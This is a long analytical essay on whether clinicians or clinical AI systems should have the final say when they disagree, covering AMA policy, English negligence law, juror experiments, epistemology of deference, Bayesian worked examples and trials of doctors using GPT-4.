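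A second AMA framework, released in October, allows a different arrangement for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that providers should first establish what the system does, how well it does it and what happens if it fails, then decide what it may do and how much oversight it needs. Accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework isn't binding, and it is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June policy that AI should never be an autonomous decision-maker, because a system with enough evidence behind it might eventually be allowed to act alone.

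### When ignoring the system is negligent

If Dr Parker withholds anticoagulants and the patient dies of a clot, the family might sue her for negligence. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, examines how English law would treat such a claim. Her article covers systems that find patterns in medical data, not generative AI such as chatbots. The family would have to show that Dr Parker's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the death. A wrong choice alone would not prove negligence, since a careful doctor can also choose wrongly.

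English courts judge reasonable care mainly by two tests. The first comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor restrained him. Doctors disagreed about whether to take these precautions, and the court found that the hospital was not negligent. Under the Bolam test, a doctor meets the standard if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

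This test alone would protect a bad practice for as long as enough doctors followed it. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a child who died after doctors did not put a breathing tube into his airway, made clear that the professional opinion must also have a logical basis. The doctor won that case too, but the Bolitho test lets a court find that an accepted practice has become indefensible, for example because a new technology has made a serious risk easy to avoid.

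If PE-TER had a better record than most doctors, the family might argue that rejecting its advice was illogical. Berz thinks that a better record alone doesn't create a duty to follow a system. One reason is that a system's record in trials may not show how it performs on a particular hospital's patients. She cites research in which models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Safety marks such as the European CE mark don't give doctors the kind of assurance they have about an approved drug.

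Even if an AI system is reliably better on average, it might not have done better in this case. Studies usually compare a system with the average doctor, and Dr Parker may be better than average at assessing clots. To win, the family would have to prove that the system's advantage was decisive for this patient and this doctor. Berz says claimants could rarely prove this in practice.

This is a good reason for a court to hesitate before blaming a doctor, but a much weaker reason for the doctor to trust her own judgement. Most doctors have no figures showing that they outperform the average, and many who think they do must be wrong. A court can find that Dr Parker's decision was reasonable even if PE-TER was more likely to be right.

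Berz also worries that a better average can conceal worse care for some patients. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. Doctors make the right decision for 880 of the 1,000, including 88 of those with the condition. A system makes the right decision for 920, but for only 65 of those with the condition. A general duty to follow the system would mean 40 more correct decisions overall, but 23 more mistakes among patients with the rare condition. A hospital that knew this could tell its doctors to follow the system except for those patients. Berz's objection applies mostly when nobody has checked the system's results for such a group, or when the group is too small to measure them.

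### What could create a duty to follow it

Berz thinks doctors could have a duty to follow an AI system under certain conditions. Regulators must have approved the system, and it must be suitable for the patient and the task. A body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service, should have endorsed it, though general acceptance by the profession could eventually replace formal endorsement. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made its recommendation, for example from a display of the test results that influenced it most.

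When all of this is true, a doctor who rejects the recommendation needs to explain why. Berz discusses what counts as a good enough reason most fully for doctors who decline to use a recommended tool at all. They can cite a patient's refusal or a case outside what the developers designed the tool for, but not "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction".

Dr Parker would probably meet this standard. She can point to the kidney disease, the old bleeds and the patient's bad experiences, and the guidelines leave treatment of such a small clot to the doctor. A colleague who chose the same treatment but rejected PE-TER because he disliked computers would be in a weaker position. He might still win, since a responsible body of doctors could support the treatment whatever his motives.

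A doctor can also be negligent for following an AI system. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating a patient's symptoms because an AI tool wrongly reports that there is no brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable, but it might not be if the doctor had used it on a kind of patient it was never tested on, or had ignored other evidence of a tumour. When the possible harm is grave and the doctor can't tell why the system produced its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

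Dr Parker should therefore record what PE-TER recommended and why she accepted or rejected it. If she or the hospital failed to keep required records, a court might interpret the gap in the patient's favour. Berz draws on a case in which an employer had failed to measure noise at work, and the court looked more favourably on the evidence of the worker who sued. The AI Act will also require users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

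These rules would make doctors explain conflicts more carefully, but they wouldn't resolve them. To resolve conflicts, Berz suggests procedures including a second medical opinion, discussion with the patient, and standing panels of experts in medicine, data science, law and ethics. She doubts that patients can be expected to decide whether a doctor or a system is more reliable. Doctors could still let a patient choose between a higher risk of bleeding and a higher risk of a clot, because that choice doesn't require the patient to judge who is the better expert.

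### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

English judges usually decide negligence claims without a jury, but American juries often decide them. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to imagine being jurors. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

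Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the system's advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting unusual advice in order to provide standard care did not help her in the same way. This is a little surprising, since lawyers had expected standard care to be the safe choice. It suggests that doctors who follow an unusual recommendation may be in less legal danger than they fear.

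A later experiment is closer to the conflicts radiologists face. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI system had done | Brain bleed | Cancer |
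|---|---|---|
| No AI system involved | 56% | 65% |
| The system also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The system found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but participants judged it more harshly when the radiologist had overridden a correct system. Agreeing with a mistaken system gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. In the brain bleed story, participants were more lenient if they also learned how often the system raised false alarms, which gave them a reason why a careful radiologist might have dismissed this alarm.

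People who read a short story online don't hear witnesses, receive a judge's instructions or argue with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. But jurors in real trials would also see only the overrides that ended badly. If a radiologist correctly dismisses 50 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real cancer, the 50 patients who avoided a biopsy have no reason to sue. A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit may therefore accept alarms she believes are false.

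The AMA is trying to change this. In November 2026 its House of Delegates voted to seek laws that would protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician.

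This policy is hard to reconcile with the third premise. Physicians claim the right to decide because they answer for the decision, so they can't also expect to be excused from answering when they use that right. Much would depend on how the laws were worded. If rejecting AI advice were simply not in itself evidence of negligence, Dr Parker would still be liable for bad care, but would be under somewhat less pressure to accept false alarms. But if a law protected every refusal, a patient harmed because a doctor ignored good advice for no reason might have nobody to sue.

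### What clinicians want

Clinicians seem to want a leading role in decisions and clearer rules about blame. In a 2019 survey by Shihab Sarwar and colleagues, 48% of 487 pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, thought diagnosis should remain mainly a human task, and 25% thought humans and AI should share it equally. Stuart McLennan and colleagues surveyed 844 German medical students for a 2022 study, and 97% considered legal rules on liability for medical AI important.

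Neither result shows whose view clinicians think should prevail in a particular disagreement. A pathologist could want diagnosis to remain a human task and still want her colleagues to follow a system that had found a tumour they missed. Both surveys also predate the widespread use of chatbots.

In the AMA's annual survey, the share of physicians using AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, although the most common uses were summarising research and writing notes. Physicians ranked clear liability rules above any other regulatory action for building trust in AI, and 88% were concerned about losing skills (AMA, 2026). Losing those skills could eventually weaken their claim to be the right people to check the system.

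The American public and physicians differ somewhat about who should be liable when an AI tool contributes to an error. In a 2021 study by Dhruv Khullar and colleagues, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 66% of the public and 57% of physicians thought the physician should be liable. Physicians were more likely than the public to choose the vendor or the healthcare organisation.

### Answering for a decision to defer

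A clinician with final authority can choose to follow the system, and she can answer for that choice too. If the patient asked Dr Parker why she had followed PE-TER, she might say that the system had usually been right when it disagreed with doctors about patients like this one, and that she had looked for a reason to treat this case differently and found none. The patient can question these reasons, and a colleague can check them.

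Doctors already answer for decisions that depend on things they can't verify themselves. A doctor who treats a dangerous potassium level relies on a laboratory machine that she could not repair or fully explain. She is responsible for noticing if the result doesn't fit the patient, and for repeating the test if the blood sample might have been damaged. Nobody thinks she must estimate the potassium level independently before she can answer for the treatment.

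Kempt and Nagel anticipate part of this objection. They regard a track record as a general argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement, and they say a physician must make her own diagnosis however accurate the system is. Their first point is right about overall accuracy, because we can't tell from it how often a system is right when a doctor disagrees. But if PE-TER had been right in 70 of its last 100 disagreements with doctors, that record would be directly relevant to the next one.

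Their second point is compatible with deferring to the system. Dr Parker can make her own diagnosis first, compare it with the system's and conclude that hers is probably wrong. Berz's view of responsibility also allows this, since she thinks what ultimately matters is whether the clinician "had reason to trust" the system. A doctor who copies the output without thinking has no such reason, even if the output is correct.

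The responsibility premise therefore supports giving Dr Parker the final authority, but it gives her no reason to prefer her own opinion when she uses that authority. A judge who must answer for a verdict should still listen to the fingerprint expert. If anything, a doctor who must answer to the patient has a stronger reason to follow whichever source is more likely to be right.

### Responsibility without control

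The argument also depends on the clinician being able to judge the system's output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in the BMJ. They describe an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

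If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient, document her decision and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient will suffer from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it. She can override the tool, but accepting its output is easier and safer for her even when she thinks it is wrong.

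The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of the systems' safety and shifts responsibility to them from developers. Clinicians already have little time or attention to spare, and they can't inspect how most systems produce their outputs. Experiments on automation bias also show that reviewers often miss a system's errors.

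The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the company that built it.

American anti-discrimination law provides an example. According to an AMA summary, the final version of a federal rule first proposed in 2022 required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor may notice that a tool often seems wrong about her Black patients, but she sees too few patients to be sure. The developer has the data to check, and a large hospital might too.

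This doesn't refute the third premise, but it shows that the premise can be applied in two ways. If the clinician must answer for the decision, she should have real control over it, which would mean enough time to review the output, information about when the system tends to fail, and no penalty for a reasonable override. If she can't have that control, whoever does have it should answer for the decision. A hospital that gives a radiologist 20 seconds to check each of an AI system's findings has made an important decision about her patients' safety, and should answer for it.

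The AMA has recently moved towards dividing responsibility in this way. Its October 2026 issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal costs. A vendor could use such a clause to make a hospital pay for the vendor's own mistakes.

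Dividing responsibility also risks each party blaming the others. If the full dose makes Dr Parker's patient bleed, the hospital might blame the doctor, the doctor might blame PE-TER's developer, and the developer might blame the hospital for using an old version. WHO suggested a fund that pays patients without proof of fault, and Berz thinks one may be worth considering in some areas. Such a fund would solve the problem of compensation, but it wouldn't give the patient an explanation or stop the same thing from happening again.

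A pilot project in Utah may test how much patients need a clinician who answers for each decision. According to an AMA resolution, a company called Doctronic has permission there to let an AI system renew prescriptions independently. For someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for years, a company that keeps good records, compensates patients for its mistakes and corrects its software may be accountable enough. Dr Parker's patient faces a harder choice, and after a serious bleed would probably want to talk to the person who recommended the drug.

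## The argument for deferring to the more accurate judge

A doctor who must answer to her patient has reason to follow whichever source is more likely to be right. If that source is an AI system, this is an argument for deferring to it.

1. Clinicians owe patients the most reliable judgement available.
2. On some questions, an AI system's judgement is more reliable than the clinician's.

Therefore, on those questions, the clinician should adopt the system's answer.

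Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, base this argument on ordinary practice. A GP who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and is more often right. They argue that doctors should treat an AI system as the expert if it outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the GP.

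They assume that such systems will exist and ask what would follow. The evidence available to them was mixed. In a 2018 study by Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues, a system got 5.5% of referral decisions about eye disease wrong, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. But the gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use patients' histories and notes. Trials of newer systems are better evidence of whether the assumption is true today.

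Bjerring and Busch also accept that other considerations can outweigh the duty to follow the system. A doctor may have practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that this makes a doctor's trained eye a mere excuse for departing from the system and leaves her to justify every departure. Bjerring and Busch are imagining a system that is better informed than the doctor, though this burden does seem unfair to a doctor who knows things the system doesn't. They leave open whether the duty to follow the system should give way to patient-centred medicine or the reverse, so they don't conclude that doctors should always defer.

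Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. A doctor who considers both the system's output and her own opinion might be right more often than she or the system would be alone. Her combined judgement would then be the most reliable one available, and she would owe the patient that judgement.

### Disagreement between equals

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discuss a more evenly matched case in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). A doctor is 80% confident that a patient has a particular skin disease, and an AI system reports a different disease with similar confidence. They compare this to a disagreement between epistemic peers, who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at answering it.

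David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the well-known example of five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become much less confident in her answer, and about as confident in her friend's. She can't dismiss $45 by assuming that $43 is right, because the disagreement calls her own calculation into question. But if her friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, she could safely assume that her friend had made a mistake.

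On this view, Dr Parker shouldn't reject PE-TER's recommendation just because she has concluded that monitoring is better. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on that conclusion, such as evidence that the system had no record of the old bleeds. If PE-TER had reported a clot in a lung that surgeons removed years ago, she could ignore that finding at once.

Other philosophers defend the "steadfast" view that someone who has reasoned well may keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. But a doctor who has reasoned badly usually thinks she has reasoned well, so she would keep her opinion too.

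If a doctor gives the system's opinion the same weight as her own, as she would a peer's, she has no more reason to choose its diagnosis than hers. Grote and Berens are therefore not quite right to say that equal weight would favour deferring to the system. To choose between the diagnoses, she would need another test, or evidence that the system is the better judge.

Grote and Berens say that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" when a system has probably learned from several experts, so Pozzi and colleagues count them among the defenders of deference. But Grote and Berens add that this applies especially to novices, and they have serious reservations. Neural networks are often overconfident, so 80% confidence may not mean the same from a network as from a doctor. The doctor also can't ask the network for its reasons, as she could ask a colleague. They conclude that deference currently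 "lacks proper epistemic support", and they worry that doctors will defer anyway to protect themselves from blame.

The lack of discussion is less of an obstacle than it seems. Christensen's diners lose confidence without comparing their working, because each knows that the other is usually right, and a calculator showing a different answer would have the same effect.

A more important difference is that the diners can all see the same bill, whereas Dr Parker and PE-TER have different evidence. Pozzi and colleagues point out that two sources that track different things can diverge without either having made a mistake. The sensible response is then to combine the evidence, but Christensen's example doesn't show how to do that.

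### Setting one's own evidence aside

The theory of epistemic authority offers a simpler answer when one source is better than the other. Linda Zagzebski and Arnon Keren both hold that an authority's word gives a listener a reason to set her other evidence aside. For Zagzebski, an authority is someone we conscientiously judge to be better than us at getting to the truth in some area. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* explains that "conscientiously" means using one's faculties as well as one can.

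Lange explains that the main argument for this view is based on track records. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. As in the earlier example, overriding it will help only if it is wrong in most of the cases she picks.

When a doctor and a more accurate AI system choose between the same two answers, they are both right or both wrong whenever they agree, so the system's higher accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. The system is therefore right in more than half of those cases. The doctor can still outperform it by picking out the cases where it is wrong, but not by trusting herself every time they disagree.

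Lange rejects this kind of deference for AI systems. Users may wrongly assume that an impressive system has already considered everything they know. They may also fail to notice when it is unreliable, because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling colleague might. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output also has no reasons left to examine. He thinks she should instead count the output as a strong reason alongside her own.

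Keren's account is also hard to apply literally to software, because it concerns what happens when an authority expresses a belief, and an AI system may have no beliefs. Lange takes this as a reason to reject accounts of authority that require beliefs, since some systems already seem to function as authorities. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue instead that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. But they think a person who has properly mastered a system can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

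Their proposal is a good account of whom a patient should trust, but it doesn't settle what the doctor should do when she disagrees with the AI half of the hybrid. She may not need a theory of authority to decide. A nurse who thinks a child's forehead feels cool will set her impression aside if the thermometer shows 39.5°C. She can do so without believing that the thermometer understands fever, because it measures temperature much better than her hand does and her hand detects nothing about the child's temperature that the thermometer misses. Whether a doctor's opinion is like the nurse's hand depends on how much it adds to the system's output.

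### Combining two opinions

Suppose that 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. An AI system has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a doctor has 80% for both. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, the doctor is no more likely to miss it when the system has missed it, and the same is true of false alarms among patients without the disease. For 1,000 patients, the results would be as follows.

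| System | Doctor | Have the disease | Don't have it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Positive | Negative | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | 162 | 4.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |

The same figures follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Before either opinion, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. A positive result from the system is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so it multiplies the odds by nine, and a negative result divides them by nine. A positive opinion from the doctor multiplies the odds by four, and a negative one divides them by four. If the system is negative and the doctor positive, the odds become 1/9 ÷ 9 × 4, or 4 to 81, which is a probability of 4.7%. If the system is positive and the doctor negative, they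 become 1/9 × 9 ÷ 4, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%.

Whether the doctor should treat depends on the treatment threshold. If it is 10%, she should treat when the probability of disease is 20% but not when it is 4.7%, so she follows the system both times. If the treatment is very safe and the threshold is only 3%, she should treat in both cases, even when she is the only one who suspects the disease. If the treatment is dangerous and the threshold is 25%, she should treat in neither case, even when the system's result is positive.

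No threshold would justify following her own opinion both times, because she would have to treat patients with a 4.7% chance of disease and withhold treatment from patients with a 20% chance. But she would also be wrong to ignore her opinion completely. A negative result from the system, considered without her opinion, implies a 1.2% chance of disease, so with a threshold of 3% she would send home all 170 patients whom only she suspected, including eight who had the disease. That threshold implies that a missed case is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so treating all 170 would have been justified, even though 162 did not have the disease.

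### When their mistakes overlap

The assumption that the doctor's and the system's errors are independent is often unrealistic. Both may rely on the same blurred scan, or the system may have learned from labels written by doctors who shared her habits. Suppose she makes 80% of the system's mistakes as well as some of her own, so that she misses eight of the 10 people with the disease whom the system misses. Her overall sensitivity and specificity are still 80%.

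| Relationship between their errors | System negative, doctor positive | System positive, doctor negative |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% | 20% |
| Doctor makes 80% of the system's mistakes | 1.8% | 40% |
| Doctor's opinion adds nothing | 1.2% | 50% |

Her disagreement now carries less weight, because she rarely catches the system's mistakes and most disagreements result from her own mistakes. She should follow the system in both cases, whether the threshold is 3%, 10% or 25%.

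In the last row, the system already contains everything the doctor knows. This would be true if, for example, she disagreed with the system at random in one case out of eight. She would still have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but her opinion would add no information to the system's. Like the nurse with her hand on the child's forehead, she could set her own opinion aside without any loss to the patient.

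The doctor is equally accurate in all three rows, so she can't tell from the accuracy figures how much weight her disagreement deserves. A hospital could find out by recording her opinion before she sees the system's output and comparing both with the eventual diagnosis. But an average across all her disagreements might hide a few in which she knew something decisive, such as that the scan belonged to another patient.

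The system's accuracy can also vary. According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, doctors' errors vary from one doctor to another, while a model's errors can affect a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. Suppose the system's sensitivity and specificity fall to 60% for one such group, while the doctor's remain at 80% and their errors are independent. The probability of disease would be about 23% when only the doctor was positive and 4% when only the system was. With a threshold of 10%, she should now follow her own opinion in both cases. The argument for deferring to the more accurate judge would still be sound, but for these patients that judge would be the doctor.

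### Trusting a system nobody can explain

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they turn their inputs into an output. Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary, whose doctor uses a neural network trained on the records of millions of people. The network gives her a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The doctor can tell her that the network is usually right, but he can't explain why her risk is so high. If the network also ranks removing both breasts far above the treatment she would prefer, he can't explain that either.

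The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have always used some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, and they still have only a rudimentary idea of how lithium works, as Funer notes in *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) when discussing London's examples. London thinks careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation.

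Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it reliably gives correct results. She can have good evidence of this without seeing inside the system, for example from tests against known cases and from its past successes and failures. But they don't think justified belief alone justifies acting on the output, since a treatment can be wrong for a patient even when the diagnosis is right.

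Bjerring and Busch reply that ordinary medicine is less deeply opaque. Mary's doctor may not understand a blood test, but some specialist does. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, a doctor can describe the people who took it in trials and how they fared. A network might rely on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would make no sense to anyone.

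Testing can provide more than this reply implies. Developers can report who was in the test group, and how often the network was right about women of Mary's age and medical history. A doctor can offer much the same information about lithium. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help provide the kind of explainability that patients' and physicians' autonomy requires. Mary would still lack an explanation of her risk, which would matter most if she could change its cause.

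Funer has a different objection. He accepts that accuracy is often enough, but he thinks a doctor's expertise only enables her to give advice, and that the advice is legitimate because the patient could question the reasons for it. This is convincing when the advice is about what to do, because the patient may want to challenge how the doctor has weighed the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed. It is less convincing when the question is whether there is a clot, since a patient gains little from debating the answer if she has good evidence that it is reliable.

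Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate system does no good if doctors distrust it or misinterpret its output, so a less accurate system that they understand could be better for patients. Researchers could test whether it is. However, Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can give users a false sense that an output is justified.

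A doctor who disagrees with a system often needs to know specifically whether it has already taken account of the fact that makes her disagree, more than she needs a full explanation. If it hasn't, her opinion adds information, as in the top row of the table, but if it has, she may be counting the same fact twice. Developers can usually list a network's inputs even when they can't explain its outputs, so Dr Parker could learn whether PE-TER had access to the record of old bleeds.

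This is harder with a system that reads the whole record, because it can read a fact without being influenced by it. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for the doctor to tell which of them mattered. She could run PE-TER again without the old bleeds and see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the system had taken them into account, and any remaining disagreement would be about how much weight they deserved.

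### When the doctor and the system agree

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second doctor steps in only when the first disagrees with the system. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Jongsma and Martin Sand object that agreement needs scrutiny too. A doctor and a system can reach the same answer for different reasons, and both can be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's confidence in a mistake.

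The danger depends on how much the doctor's and the system's errors overlap. If their errors are independent, as in the example, they both miss the disease in only two of the 100 people who have it. If she also makes 80% of the system's mistakes, they both miss eight, and the probability of disease when both are positive falls from 80% to 52%. A doctor who treats the system's agreement as an independent second opinion would then be far too confident.

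Pozzi and colleagues go too far in saying that, without knowing who is right, nobody is justified in scrutinising disagreements more than agreements. When a doctor and a system give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but when they agree, both may be right. With independent errors, the system is wrong in 31% of disagreements, while the shared answer is wrong in fewer than 3% of agreements. Even with the overlapping errors, the figures are 14% and 9%. A hospital with few spare doctors should therefore send them to the disagreements first, but also check a random sample of the agreements, or it will never discover which mistakes its doctors and software share.

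### The case against any general rule

The calculations above apply to a yes-or-no question with known error rates. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma think most conflicts between doctors and AI systems are more complicated, and they oppose any standard rule for resolving them. They accept that some outputs can be used on their own, such as those of imaging systems that detect diabetic eye disease, but regard these as exceptions. More often, in their view, doctors must weigh the output against other evidence and the patient's values, and the doctor and the system may each be partly right.

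They are equally critical of a general habit of overruling machines. They see a clear example of the dangers in the 2015 crash on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overrode a computerised safety system. However, they note a lack of documented incidents of this kind with medical AI.

In their view, a disagreement can improve a decision if it makes the doctor stop and think. She might revise her estimate of how advanced a disease is, repeat a test, change a dose or refer the patient to another specialist, all without proving either side wrong. They accept that deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking a colleague are each sometimes appropriate, depending on why the doctor and the AI disagree.

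This is a sensible description of good practice, but it gives a doctor little guidance when she has to act quickly. Pozzi and colleagues reject mandatory second opinions partly because an embolism must be treated promptly, but their own suggestions of repeating tests and consulting specialists also take time. The doctor has to decide even if the disagreement is never resolved. While Dr Parker reflects, her patient receives no anticoagulants, which is what she already favoured. A compromise isn't necessarily safe either, since a short course of anticoagulants might be too little to prevent another clot but enough to cause a bleed.

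The wider literature offers little more help. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found that concrete guidance on the skills physicians need to work with AI remained ambiguous. Some articles held that doctors need not fully understand a system if someone can validate its results, while others warned against doctors becoming technicians who blindly follow it.

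A hospital can have rules for particular kinds of conflict even though no single rule fits them all. For instance, it could decide in advance that when a well-tested system flags a large clot and the doctor sees none, she should start treatment unless the patient is at high risk of bleeding, and ask a colleague to read the scan. Such a rule would sometimes be wrong, but a tired doctor judging each case from scratch would sometimes be wrong too.

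Lange proposes a default that a doctor could apply fairly quickly. Under this default, she should defer to a system with an established advantage unless the question is outside the area in which it has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or she has relevant evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. In principle, Lange recommends weighing all the evidence, but this default is closer to deference with exceptions. For example, a doctor with a 3% threshold might be right to treat a patient for whom the system's result was negative, even if she has no special evidence.

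Dr Parker could invoke at least two of these exceptions. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so an experienced doctor who disagrees with it is about as reliable, and its recommendation may not account for the patient's fear or stable appearance. She would have good reason not to defer, but none of the exceptions is a reason to think monitoring is safer than the drug. She would still have to compare the risk of another clot with the risk of another bleed.

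## Does the clinician's last word improve results?

Exceptions like Lange's help patients only if doctors can tell when to use them. The fourth premise of the argument for the clinician is that giving her the last word leaves patients at least as well off. Researchers have run many trials of doctors using AI, but only some of the results bear directly on this claim.

Most trials compare clinicians who use an AI system with clinicians who don't. If the first group does better, a hospital has a reason to buy the system, but this doesn't show whose judgement should prevail when they disagree. Testing that requires comparing clinicians who use the system with the system alone. Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis in 75 of 100 cases by themselves and in 82 with the system's help, while the system alone is right in 90. Eight more patients would then have had the right diagnosis if the system's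 answer had been final.

What a study measures also matters. Researchers can score doctors on written cases, called vignettes, in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn whether patients lived longer or had fewer strokes. A vignette also spares the doctor and the system much of the work of diagnosis, because its author has already decided which facts to include. An ideal test of the fourth premise would randomly assign real patients either to a system acting alone or to a clinician who could overrule it, and compare how the patients fared. Almost none of the existing evidence meets this standard.

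### When the combination does worse

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. At least 20 of them were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). On average, people using an AI system did better than people without one, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

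Whether combining people with an AI system improved accuracy depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. If so, the clinician's last word helps most where the system is weakest, and may become harmful as the system improves.

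That pattern is an average over very different tasks, and most of the experiments predate the spread of chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, examined the question in medicine. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, and half of them could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They earned marks for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, and choosing the next steps. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, yet GPT-4 working alone on the same cases scored far higher than either group.

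The trial doesn't quite show that doctors spoil good advice, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use it. A doctor who asks a chatbot one narrow question and never sees its full diagnosis hasn't overruled anything. The marking may also have favoured GPT-4, which can produce a thorough list of evidence in seconds.

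### Later trials on written cases and records

The table compares Goh's trial with three later studies. Whenever clinicians used the system, they gave the final answer. The first three rows show marks out of 100 (medians in the first row, averages in the other two), and the last row shows the share of patients whose diagnosis was correct or very close.

| Task, system and year | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
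|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Emergency diagnosis, o1-preview (2026) | 50% and 55% | Not tested | 67% |

The second row comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases taken from real patients' records. They received the information in stages, as they would on a ward. Giving the doctors the last word seems to have worsened the results very little. But the researchers ran GPT-4 alone only 25 times, so the true difference could be anything from about nine points in GPT-4's favour to about seven in favour of the doctors who used it.

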